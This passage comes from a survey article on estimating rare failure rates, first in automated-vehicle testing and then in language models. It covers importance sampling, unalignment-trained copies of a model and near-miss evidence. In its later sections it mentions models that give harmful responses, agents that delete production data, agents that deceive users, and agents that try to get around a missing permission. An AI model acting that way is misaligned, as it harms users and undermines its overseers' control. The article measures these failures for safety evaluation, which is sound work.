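Subset simulation, also called multilevel splitting, also works in stages but needs no q. It treats a rare failure as the last in a series of fairly common steps. Suppose 10% of cut-ins come within some distance of a crash, 10% of those come within a shorter distance, and so on through six levels, the last of which is a crash. The crash probability is then 0.1⁶, or one in a million. At each level, testers keep the cases that came close enough to a crash and produce the next batch by making small random changes to them, chosen so that the batch keeps its natural proportions. If the cases in each batch were independent,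 about 31,000 tests in total would estimate the probability to within 20%, compared with 96 million by ordinary sampling.

In practice, the cases in subset simulation aren't independent, since all those in the last batch may descend from a few early ones. The method also needs a measure of how close each case came to failure. The distance between vehicles works well for cut-ins, but a crash that occurs without warning has no intermediate levels for the method to step through.

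### From three numbers to hundreds

Describing a stretch of traffic takes far more than the three numbers that describe a cut-in. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) simulated six vehicles on 2 kilometers of Interstate 80 in California. An autopilot drove one, and neural networks trained to imitate recorded drivers drove the other five. About 500 numbers defined each run, including starting positions, speeds and 404 parameters of the imitation network, so the search could alter how the other drivers behaved as well as where they started. The search shifted toward runs in which other cars boxed in the autopilot and the cars behind it drove 20% faster.

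The altered traffic produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events (times to collision below a set threshold) as ordinary sampling. The paper also reports that testing was 10 to 300 times faster per processor than on a real road, but much of that speedup comes from a simulator that can run 30 times faster than real time.

These factors don't count the simulations needed to find q. For an autopilot that relied on lidar, O'Kelly and colleagues used 500,000 simulations to find q and another 100,000 to estimate the rates. For the rarest event, the standard error was 9 per million, compared with 14 from 100,000 ordinary simulations. But using all 600,000 for ordinary sampling would have reduced it to 5 or 6. For a second autopilot, which used a camera, the search took only 20,000 simulations. The next 50,000 gave a standard error of 18 per million, compared with 46 for ordinary sampling, so the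 method did save simulations in that case.

Importance sampling is harder in high dimensions because a drive's weight is the product of the weights at every step. Suppose changing the traffic's behavior at one step raises the average squared weight by 10%. Over 100 independent steps, the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. A few drives then have enormous weights and nearly all the others have weights close to zero, so thousands of tests may provide no more information than one. If the tester changes the traffic's behavior at only three steps, the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.33.

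Feng, Yan and colleagues built a simulated highway on this principle in 2021 and called it the naturalistic and adversarial driving environment. It alters only the critical variables at critical moments and leaves everything else at its natural probability, as Yang, Bai and colleagues explain in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024). The surrounding cars might drive normally for minutes until one of them is in a position to force a crash, and the test makes the dangerous maneuver more likely only at that point. All the other steps have a weight of 1. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an environment of this kind needed 27 to 36 times fewer tests than ordinary simulation to estimate the crash rates of three vehicles. Each test was a 20-second overtaking maneuver defined by more than 1,400 numbers.

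In 2023 Feng, Sun and colleagues published a method in *Nature*, called dense reinforcement learning, that teaches the cars around the vehicle being tested when to drive dangerously. In ordinary reinforcement learning, software tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. If the reward is for causing a crash, the software almost never receives it and has to learn from long periods in which nothing happens. Dense reinforcement learning removes these periods from the training data. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility for automated vehicles, says the method drops long spans of responsible driving and keeps moments such as another driver running a red light. The researchers tested a real automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to surround it with simulated traffic. They report that testing with this method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster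 than testing in naturalistic traffic.

Such factors are hard to compare between studies because they depend on what the researchers count and tend to be larger for rarer events, where ordinary sampling is slower. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, adjusted the environment at every step of a small grid game in which an agent had to avoid lava. Their method needed 552 games, 35 times fewer than the 19,306 that ordinary sampling needed. It needed only 9 times fewer steps, because its games lasted longer.

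### Missed failure regions

Cross-entropy search and subset simulation both look for new failures near those already found. If a vehicle can fail in two very different ways, the search may find only one of them.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves how misleading this can be. In a simple version of its example, a system fails if a random disturbance is more than 4 standard deviations above or below its average. Each side contributes about 32 failures per million, so the true rate is about 63. A tester who knows only about the upper side draws disturbances centered 4 standard deviations above the average. To reach the lower side, a draw would have to fall 8 standard deviations below that center, which happens less than once in a quadrillion draws. The estimate will be about 32 per million, half the true rate, and more tests of the same kind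 will shrink its margin of error as usual, making the tester more confident in it.

The same thing happened in their experiments with a two-dimensional problem in which failures occurred in two separate regions. Cross-entropy search with a single bell-shaped q found only one region and underestimated the rate by about half, although its reported error was mostly below 5%. Subset simulation underestimated the rate by 30% to 40%. Cross-entropy search did well with a q made of two bell curves, but to choose two, a tester has to know or guess that there are two regions.

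This problem might have affected some of O'Kelly and colleagues' results, though they don't mention it. They compared importance sampling with ordinary sampling at four danger thresholds for each autopilot, and importance sampling gave the lower estimate in seven of the eight comparisons. The largest gap was for the camera-based autopilot, where importance sampling gave 190 dangerous events per million runs and ordinary sampling gave 432, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. The eight comparisons aren't independent, because every event below one threshold is also below the next, so chance could still explain the pattern.

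A test can also miss failures because testers identify critical moments using a surrogate, a simple model that stands in for the real vehicle. When Yang and colleagues used a surrogate that drove more cautiously than the vehicle being tested, the test rarely included situations that the surrogate would have survived, and its estimate never converged to the true crash rate. Combining normal, aggressive and cautious surrogates gave correct estimates for all three vehicles they tried. To check this, they needed between 70 and 157 million ordinary simulations for each vehicle, which importance sampling is supposed to make unnecessary.

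Vehicle developers have a particular reason to worry about missed regions, because automated vehicles may crash where human drivers rarely do. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand. If q concentrates on extreme situations, such crashes rarely appear in the sample and carry large weights when they do, like the unmodeled situation in the worked example.

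### A bound instead of an estimate

Arief and colleagues propose calculating an upper bound on the failure rate that remains valid even if the search misses some failures. Their method starts with a batch of tests from any search procedure. It then treats every case as a failure unless the tests show that it is safe, and uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of this larger set. A neural network simplifies the set's boundary, because a jagged boundary would require thousands of components in q.

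The bound depends on the assumption that a vehicle that is safe in one case is also safe in every milder case. For instance, if it can avoid a crash when the car ahead brakes at 5 meters per second squared, it must also be able to avoid one at 3. A few safe results can then rule out failures across a large range of cases. The method counts all remaining cases as failures, including any failure region that the search missed.

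In Arief and colleagues' driving example, a vehicle follows a human driver for 60 seconds while the driver's acceleration changes at random every 4 seconds. Ten thousand ordinary simulations produced no crashes. They say their method could check whether the crash rate is below one in 100 million with 1,000 simulations in under seven minutes, while ordinary sampling would take 3.7 months.

The assumption held only approximately even in this example, where the vehicle followed a simple formula for keeping its distance. It is essentially the property that Li and colleagues call rationality, which most of the autopilots they tested lacked. Without the assumption, a safe result shows only that the tested case is safe, and counting every other case as a failure gives a bound near 100%.

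So the bound is most trustworthy for simple controllers, whose failures are also the easiest to find by other means. For complex software, testers no longer have to assume that they haven't missed a region, but they do have to assume that milder cases are always safer. That may still be progress, because they can look for counterexamples by taking hard cases that the vehicle passed, making them easier, and checking whether it fails.

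### When the driving model is wrong

Importance sampling can't correct an error in p. If the severe situation in the worked example actually arises on 2 trips in 10,000 instead of 1, the true rate is 4 per million, but the estimate will still approach 2 per million however many tests are run. The reported margin of error covers only random variation from sampling.

A single curve fitted to all the cut-ins is most likely to be wrong in the tail, which holds the rare, dangerous cases that matter most, and the error there may be large. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, therefore divide the data into ranges and fit a separate curve to each, so that every range gets exactly its recorded share of cut-ins. This reduces the influence of ordinary driving on the tail, but the tail still contains few recorded cases.

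Even a simple measure of exposure, such as distance driven, can be uncertain. Huang and colleagues count the same lane changes from the same cars as the 2016 study, but report a distance of over 2 million miles instead of 1.3 million. Using the larger distance would lower every rate per mile by about a third.

Correcting p doesn't require new tests. The weight is p divided by q, and the testers know q exactly because they chose it. If they get better recordings, or the developer wants to move to a city with more cut-ins, they can recalculate the weights and reuse the old results. The new estimate may be less precise, since q was designed for the old traffic, and it is valid only if the old tests covered every situation in which the vehicle can fail in the new city.

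Liu and colleagues checked their driving model against real crashes. They simulated human traffic at Mcity and got 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records from 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types was close to Ann Arbor's. This is a stronger check than fitting curves to cut-ins because it tests the rare events themselves. But it covers only crashes between human drivers, who may behave differently around an automated vehicle.

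### Estimating a rate or searching for failures

Many test tools generate dangerous situations without estimating a crash rate. Adaptive stress testing, for example, uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a crash. Developers can use such a sequence to find and fix a fault. But the most likely crash may account for most of the total crash rate or for a tiny part of it, and the search can't show which. Failures found this way have no importance weights, because nobody knows how likely the search was to reach them.

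Importance sampling gives the probability of each failure in real use, which O'Kelly and colleagues consider essential for deciding what to repair first. However, it requires q to remain a known distribution that covers every possible failure, whereas a failure search can explore any scenario and change its strategy at any time. A search also doesn't need an accurate p, because any crash it finds in a realistic situation is a real fault, even if the estimate of how often that situation occurs is wrong by a factor of ten.

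When a search finds a new kind of crash, testers can add the region where it occurs to q. In the worked example, this would have changed the estimate from 2 to 3. Importance sampling can also find faults by itself, because it runs many dangerous cases.

Liu and colleagues combined pass-or-fail tests with a rate estimate when they evaluated Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system. The first part resembles a driving exam, with 14 unweighted scenarios at several levels of difficulty, and the system failed 8 of them. It crashed in 14 of the 46 cut-in cases, but that 30% is not its crash rate in ordinary driving, because the testers chose more cases from the high-risk range.

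For the second part, the system drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity in traffic that importance sampling had made more dangerous. Its estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also revealed faults that the exam did not test for. On one small roundabout, the system replanned its path when another car edged in, and then stayed stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions relative to each other, so a fixed scenario would probably have missed it. The developers later corrected the fault.

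Importance sampling was helpful but not indispensable for a vehicle that crashed once per 330 miles, since ordinary simulation would have needed about 32,000 miles to estimate the rate to within 20%. Ordinary simulation would need 32 million miles to do the same for a vehicle as safe as a human driver. Testers would also have so few crashes to learn from that they would find it much harder to tell whether q had missed a region.

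## Estimating rare outputs of language models

Vehicle researchers have to estimate from recordings how likely each traffic situation is, and importance sampling can't correct errors in these estimates. With a language model, only the prompt's probability has to be estimated, because it depends on what users ask. The probability of a response given the prompt can be calculated exactly. The model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software draws the next token accordingly. Anyone with access to these probabilities can multiply those of the drawn tokens to get the probability of the whole response.

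### Unusual requests and unusual responses

A failure can be rare because few users make the request that triggers it (low exposure, in the exposure identity) or because the model seldom responds badly to a request that many users make (low failure probability).

Suppose two models each fail in one response per million. The first always fails on one prompt in a million and never on any other. The second has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given prompt. If a tester sends one ordinary prompt a million times, the second model has a 63% chance of failing at least once, while the first will almost certainly pass. An attacker who finds a prompt that the first model fails on can make it fail every time, but the second model will fail no more often for an attacker than for anyone else.

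### Random inputs to very small models

Wu and Hilton (2024) began the work on rare inputs in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They always took the model's most likely next token, so the response had no randomness, and estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the top choice.

Wu and Hilton used eight types of artificial input, including English words in random order and hexadecimal characters. They drew each token independently, so they knew the exact probability of every input. Their models had one, two or four layers, and the target tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model 65,536 times. With that many runs, ordinary sampling has a 6% chance of producing a one-in-a-million event at least once.

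"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two approaches. Importance sampling searches for inputs that trigger the target token, then corrects for having sampled them more often than they would normally occur. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find such an input. It runs the model on ordinary inputs and records its activations, the internal numbers from which the model calculates its output. In the main version, the tester splits each record into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, treating the two parts as independent. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion combinations, some of which may produce the target token.

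Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was usually more accurate than extrapolation. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling works only if the search succeeds. If a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a certain password, the search will probably never find the password, and the estimate will be zero.

### Scoring an estimate of one in a billion

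Zero estimates make it difficult to compare methods. Let r be the true probability divided by the estimate. The score that Wu and Hilton used is then

**loss = r − ln(r) − 1**

An estimate that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one that is ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, however good the method's other estimates are. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. A developer can't do that for a real failure, because its true probability is what the developer is trying to estimate.

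In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also built an estimator that applies multilevel splitting (the staged method described in the previous section) to activations, and tested it on small models of the same kind.

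The ranking of the methods depended on the relative penalties for underestimates and overestimates. When the penalties were about equal, the new estimator outperformed the strongest competing method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the penalty for underestimates was much larger, Wu and Hilton's recombination method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

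This method's overestimates seem to come from treating the two parts of each record as independent when they aren't. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer overestimates, but the same mistake isn't guaranteed to produce them on a larger model or for a different kind of failure.

Even the true probabilities in this work are uncertain for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton obtained them by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. A model would output a one-in-a-billion token about four times in that many runs, and the 95% margin of error on a count of four is nearly as large as the count.

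### Artificial prompts for commercial models

RARETRAP applies subset simulation to full-size models and needs only their responses. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate how often a prompt leads to a runaway response. They counted two kinds of runaway response, those of at least 20,000 tokens and those that repeated themselves almost entirely, according to a score based on the share of distinct two-, three- and four-token sequences.

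To generate a prompt, the method draws 200 random numbers, converts them into 40 positions in the token space of a second, usually smaller, model, and picks the token nearest to each position. The resulting prompt will rarely resemble anything a user would type, but its probability is well defined and small changes to the 200 numbers give related prompts, both of which subset simulation requires. Eshra and colleagues begin with 1,000 prompts and at each level keep the 10% with the longest or most repetitive responses.

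The researchers tested 10 models with published weights on both events. With prompts generated from the same small model, the probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from about 1 in 760 for one of Nvidia's Nemotron models to 1 for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which reached that length on all 200 prompts it received.

They also tested two commercial models, on length only. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting had an estimated 1.3% probability of reaching 20,000 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high setting, the estimate was about 1 in 3,000. That estimate took 3,700 prompts, and ordinary sampling with the same number would have produced one such response on average. When GPT-5.4 hit the limit, it had nearly always used all its tokens on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text.

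These probabilities change with the prompt generator. When the researchers generated prompts from Nemotron Nano 9B itself, its responses exceeded 20,000 tokens on 55% of them, compared with 0.9% on prompts from the smaller model. Neither figure is more correct, since each measures the rate on a different set of prompts. Eshra and colleagues say their results should be read as controlled reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". A developer could use them to compare two models on the same artificial prompts, but not to forecast how often users will see a runaway response. The prompts are unusual enough that, in the Claude tests, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial sample.

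The accuracy of the smallest estimates is also uncertain. In four cases, Eshra and colleagues compared the average of five RARETRAP runs with ordinary sampling, and the results agreed, but they make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events. For the open-weight models, they always took the most likely token, so a given prompt always had the same result. The two commercial models drew their tokens at random, so a prompt that produced one very long response might not do so again. The estimates for these models therefore mix unusual prompts with unusual responses.

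### The same request 10,000 times

The other studies hold the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model responds badly to it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. An automated judge found 1.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's most likely responses harmful, but when the researchers drew 10,000 random responses to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

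The judge may have flagged some of these responses by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response to 63% of the requests even if all of them were harmless. Olmo's result suggests that the judge's false-alarm rate is lower, since at a rate above about 2 in 100,000 it would have flagged responses to more than 18% of Olmo's requests. At that rate, false alarms could explain at most 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points, unless the judge is less accurate on Llama's responses.

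Drawing 10,000 responses to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model, one less likely to refuse, by adding a fixed vector to its activations. They weighted each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it. To keep the weights from varying too much, they could mix the two models' token probabilities, or use the unsafe version only for the first few tokens and let the original model generate the rest. After the switch, the two probabilities are the same at every step, so the weight stops changing. Vehicle researchers similarly altered traffic only at critical moments. Angell and colleagues chose the settings with the cross-entropy method.

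The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary responses but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

Because each estimate took less computation, the researchers could also test how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response was about one in a million for "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" and 19% for "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" The lower figure is too small to check against 10,000 ordinary responses, so the exact ratio is uncertain. But a test that included only the first wording would have missed the high rate of harmful responses to the second.

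Angell and colleagues then tried to predict the worst case among requests they hadn't tested. If 1% of requests carry a risk above some threshold, the chance that at least one of the next 100 does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. They estimated these percentages from 30% of the reworded requests, and their predictions for the other 70% were accurate. The test was fairly easy because the random split put versions of the same request in both groups. The calculation, which is related to Anthropic's extrapolation method, predicts the risk of the worst request rather than the average failure rate.

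### Texts that are too hard for children

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to sample rare responses without using a modified model. The researchers studied a tiny model that writes children's stories, and asked how often it would continue a fixed opening with text that is very hard to read. Their sampler takes one continuation, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It accepts or rejects the new version with a preference for higher difficulty scores, and the researchers correct for that preference afterwards. The method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could with the same number of generated tokens, about 400 million.

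Many of the highest-scoring texts were nonsense, such as a name followed by the syllable "ru" repeated more than 50 times. The readability formula counts the characters in each word, so it rates a very long word as advanced prose. The sampler correctly found texts with high scores, but a publisher of children's stories probably wouldn't worry about these. The estimates for the rarest texts were rough. Doubling the number of steps changed some of them by nearly 100%, although Dorman and colleagues think the order of magnitude is right.

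### A copy of the model that fails often

Angell and colleagues need examples of harmful responses to build their unsafe version, and examples may be hard to find if the failure is very rare. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a modified copy of the model instead, in four steps:

1. Draw a batch of responses from the copy, which starts out identical to the original.
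2. Adjust the copy to raise a score that tracks progress toward the event, with a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities.
3. Repeat this 300 times, strengthening the penalty when the importance weights become too uneven.
4. Freeze the copy, draw fresh responses, and use the importance weights to correct the count of those that contain the event.

Without the penalty, the copy may learn one easy way to produce the event and neglect the others. Suppose the event is that a story mentions a sorceress. A copy that always introduces her in the first sentence would almost never write stories in which she first appears at the end. Those stories would be a missed failure region, so most estimates of the event's probability would be too low.

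Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). The rarest had a probability of about one in a billion. In most events, a given token appeared somewhere in the next 10 to 50 tokens. Others required three particular words, or text that a simple classifier rated as profane.

The researchers chose single tokens because they could check the answer. At each step of an ordinary run, they recorded the probability that the target token would come next, and added up these probabilities until the token appeared. Every run contributed to the estimate, even if the token never appeared. With about a million runs, they estimated the probabilities of the rarest tokens with a standard error of about 1%. Counting appearances would have taken around 100 billion runs to reach a standard error of 10% for a one-in-a-billion event.

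In this setting, for tokens rarer than one in 10 million, Iterative Unalignment was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the compute needed to train the copy. The estimates were still rough, because with 128 samples from the trained GPT-2 copy, the 95th-percentile error averaged about 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 15. If the true rate were one in 100 million, the tester might report anything from one in 1.5 billion to one in 7 million.

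The advantage was smaller for more complicated events. For three words in any order, with a combined probability of about 1 in 270,000, the method was 11 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. For three common words in a fixed order, which appeared in about 1 in 390 responses, it needed about 60 times more computing than ordinary sampling, because training the copy took far more computing than waiting for the event to appear. Gemma-2 needed more samples than GPT-2 for the same accuracy, which may be due to its larger vocabulary.

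Yang and colleagues also tried Dorman and colleagues' method on five single-token events, with 38% more computing than they gave their own method. It gave reasonable estimates for the two most common events. For the three rarest, with probabilities of about two in a million or less, the event never occurred and the estimate was zero. Yang and colleagues used the same settings for all five events, so Dorman and colleagues might have gotten better results.

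### What testers would need for an agent

None of these papers estimates how often a frontier agent that uses tools misbehaves. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a production database, but their experiments use short texts. Eshra and colleagues tested frontier models, but measured only how much the models wrote.

| Study | What varies | Event | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
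| Wu and Hilton | Input | A given token is the model's top choice | The model's weights |
| Parulekar and Liu | Input | A given token is the model's top choice | The model's activations |
| Eshra and colleagues | Input | Very long or repetitive response | Responses |
| Angell and colleagues | Response | Harmful, flattering or invented content, according to a judge | The model's weights |
| Dorman and colleagues | Response | Extreme readability score or probability | Responses |
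| Yang and colleagues | Response | Chosen tokens or profanity | The model's weights |

To estimate how often a model fails in real use, testers need the distribution of inputs it receives there. None of the studies has this distribution, so they use random tokens, artificial prompts or a fixed list of requests. Angell and colleagues suggest building a model of ordinary users as a next step. A developer could also take prompts from its own logs, as deployment simulation does, and estimate the failure probability for each one.

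This would still miss failures that need an unusual prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one prompt in 10,000 causes a failure 19% of the time and all others do so one time in a million. The overall rate is then 20 failures per million responses. A developer who samples 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of drawing no risky ones, and would then report about one failure per million even with a perfect estimate for every sampled prompt.

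An agent's input also includes the results of its tool calls. Testers don't need to know how likely each result is, because those probabilities cancel in the importance weight. If the original agent and the modified copy send the same command from the same state, each result is equally likely for both. Angell and colleagues give a formula like this for conversations with several turns, with only the model's own probabilities left in it, but they haven't tested it. Testers would still need realistic tools for the copy to use, and these are as hard to provide here as in deployment simulation.

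A model's developer can use the methods that require access to its weights, but most outside auditors can't. Dorman and colleagues' method requires only the model's responses and the ability to have it continue a partial response. RARETRAP needs even less access, though its estimates apply to artificial prompts.

The methods that search for very rare events also need a score that shows progress toward failure. Length measures this directly for a runaway response, since a response of 10,000 tokens is halfway to 20,000. An agent's progress toward deceiving its user is much harder to measure. Yang and colleagues suggest scoring a necessary step instead. For a failure in which an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, testers could train the copy to issue delete commands more often and use a separate check to identify which runs count as failures.

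But an agent can also destroy data by overwriting a file or running a script. If the score rewards only delete commands, the copy will rarely use these other methods, and most estimates will leave them out. This is the problem of missed failure regions again, and the penalty in Iterative Unalignment can't solve it. Yang and colleagues say that the observed weights can't guarantee that the copy covers methods nobody has seen.

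Finally, estimating a failure rate requires deciding whether each run is a failure. Software can detect a token with certainty, but detecting an agent's misbehavior usually requires a judge, whose false alarms can far outnumber real failures when failures are rare. Importance sampling doesn't remove these false alarms, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's runs.

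The final estimate would also be very hard to check. Confirming a one-in-a-billion rate would require 100 billion ordinary runs, which would take 10,000 copies of an agent about 190 years at ten minutes per task. Yang and colleagues avoided these runs by adding up token probabilities, but that method doesn't work for an event like deception.

### How weights grow over a long run

As with a simulated drive, the weight of a whole run is the product of the ratios at every step. If the original model is 5% more likely than the copy to take each step, each ratio is 1.05, and the weight of a 100-step run is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131. Suppose the copy makes most failures 1,000 times more common, so that a typical one has a weight of 0.001. A single failing run with a weight of 131 would then count as much as 131,000 typical ones, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on whether the sample included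 it.

In practice, the ratios are above 1 at some steps and below 1 at others, so they partly cancel. Suppose each ratio is 1.05 or 0.95 with equal probability. The average squared weight, which determines how many samples the tester needs, then grows by 0.25% per step. It is 1.28 after 100 steps, which requires few extra samples, but about 70 billion after 10,000 steps. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the method worked about as well on texts of 50 tokens, the longest they tested, as on texts of 10, but a coding agent can easily write tens of thousands of tokens in one task.

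Testers can limit the problem by modifying the agent only briefly, as Angell and colleagues do when they switch back to the original model after a few tokens. For an agent, the modified part could be a single decision. Suppose a company's logs show that one task in 1,000 reaches a point where the agent lacks a permission it needs. Testers could start from those points and estimate the probability that the agent's next command tries to get around the restriction. If that probability averaged one in 100,000, these points would account for one attempt per 100 million tasks. Because the command is short, its weight would stay manageable, and a judge would have only one action to assess.

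The estimate would leave out cases where the agent first tries something permitted and looks for a way around the restriction 50 steps later. To include them, the testers would have to modify the agent at that later point too. But the original agent might reach that point so rarely that no log contains it.

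## Near misses as evidence about failures that have not occurred

When a failure is too rare to appear in any log, testers can count the events that came close to it. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, reported that near-crashes were roughly 10 to 15 times as frequent as crashes. A driving study with too few crashes to analyze may therefore still have hundreds of near-crashes. To estimate a crash rate from near-crashes, researchers need to know how many occur for each crash and whether that ratio holds for the vehicle they are testing.

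### How close is close?

Time to collision, used above to describe cut-ins, does not show how hard a crash would be to prevent. Suppose one car is closing on the vehicle ahead at 15 meters per second from 30 meters away, and another is closing at 3 meters per second from 6 meters away. Both are 2 seconds from a collision, but the first car must brake much harder to avoid it.

Required braking measures the difference. If the car ahead keeps its speed, the braking needed to avoid it is the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap, which gives 3.75 meters per second squared for the faster car and 0.75 for the slower one. *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022) also describes the Brake Threat Number, which divides required braking by the hardest braking the vehicle can manage. Above 1, braking can no longer prevent the collision. If both cars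 can brake at 7.5 meters per second squared, their numbers are 0.5 and 0.1.

At intersections, researchers often identify near misses by post-encroachment time, the interval between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there. Analysts in the 100-Car study instead used their own judgment, counting an event as a near-crash when somebody had to brake, steer or accelerate close to the vehicle's limits to avoid a crash. Such judgments are hard to make consistently. *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* (2024) notes that near-crashes are hard to define and their severity is hard to rate, since there is no impact to measure.

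### Fewer near misses, more crashes

The inference from near misses rests on one equation:

**crash rate = near-miss rate × crashes per near miss**

Near-miss rates are certain to rank two systems correctly by safety only if both have the same number of crashes per near miss. Suppose one automated vehicle has 100 near misses per million miles and one crash for every 50 near misses, so it crashes twice per million miles. Another has 50 near misses per million miles but one crash for every 10, so it crashes five times. The second vehicle looks twice as safe if judged by near misses, although it crashes two and a half times as often.

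This number could differ for a vehicle that keeps long gaps and brakes early. Such a vehicle will have few near misses in ordinary traffic, but if it occasionally fails to detect an obstacle, it won't brake, and most of those failures will cause a crash rather than a near miss.

A developer could measure the ratio of crashes to near misses directly, but by Kalra and Paddock's formula, estimating it to within 20% would take about 96 crashes. With that many crashes, the developer could estimate the crash rate without using near misses. In practice, the ratio has to come from another source, such as human drivers, an earlier version of the software, or less serious crashes.

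### What the 100-Car data show

Guo and colleagues tested whether near-crashes can substitute for crashes, using the 69 crashes with complete data and 761 near-crashes from the 100-Car study. In their statistical model, a driver's expected number of crashes rises by 23% with each additional near-crash, from about 0.1 for a driver with none to about 0.8 for one with ten. They also found that every contributing factor that appeared in crashes appeared in near-crashes too.

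The number of crashes per near-crash, however, varied enormously with the type of conflict.

| Conflict | Crashes | Near-crashes | Near-crashes per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 24 | 48 | 2 |
| Vehicle ahead | 15 | 380 | 25 |
| Vehicle behind | 12 | 70 | 6 |
| Vehicle in the next lane | 1 | 115 | 115 |
| Object in the road | 9 | 6 | 0.7 |
| All types | 69 | 761 | 11 |

A device that prevented every conflict with the vehicle ahead would have prevented half of the near-crashes but only 15 of the 69 crashes (22%). Part of this difference comes from what the study counted as a crash. Of the 24 single-vehicle crashes, 18 were light contacts or tire strikes, which can easily happen without a dramatic maneuver first.

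Guo and colleagues also found that the ratio differed significantly with traffic density, road alignment (such as curves) and road surface, but not with the driver's gender or age, the lighting or the weather. With only 69 crashes, though, a test could easily miss a real difference.

The drivers' reactions are more worrying for applying these ratios to automated vehicles. In conflicts with the vehicle ahead, the driver reacted in all 377 near-crashes for which this was recorded, but in only 5 of 14 crashes. This is partly because a near-crash, by definition, requires somebody to take evasive action. Guo and colleagues don't consider this a problem for their study of what makes driving riskier. But if most crashes would have been near-crashes had somebody reacted, then the number of crashes per near miss depends on how reliably the driver reacts, which changes when software takes over.

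Near-crashes worked reasonably well for finding risk factors. When Guo and colleagues added them to the crash data, their estimates of how much factors such as drowsiness and distraction increase risk became more precise but consistently smaller. A factor that looks dangerous in the combined data therefore probably increases crash risk by at least the estimated amount. Such an estimate helps a researcher decide whether to worry about drowsiness, but it doesn't give a crash rate.

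Jonasson and Rootzén (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, got less encouraging results. They examined cases in the same data in which the recording car hit, or nearly hit, the vehicle ahead, and found a severe discrepancy between near-crashes and crashes with both of their methods. They concluded that these crashes had little relevance for improving traffic safety. That is plausible because many were minor (police reports exist for only 4 of the 15 crashes with a vehicle ahead), so the discrepancy may be due as much to the crashes as to the near-crashes.

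Researchers have since tried to separate near-crashes by severity. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), published by the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, reports on 2,000 near-crashes from SHRP 2 that analysts rated by hand. It supports using near-crashes to study high- and moderate-severity events, but leaves the search for better substitutes for extreme crashes to future research. Developers need substitutes most for extreme crashes because these are the hardest to count.

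### Why disengagements mislead

Companies that test automated vehicles on public roads usually begin with a safety driver behind the wheel. A disengagement occurs when that person takes over or the system hands back control. For years, California required companies to report their disengagements and test miles, so anyone could calculate disengagements per mile, which looked like a near-miss rate.

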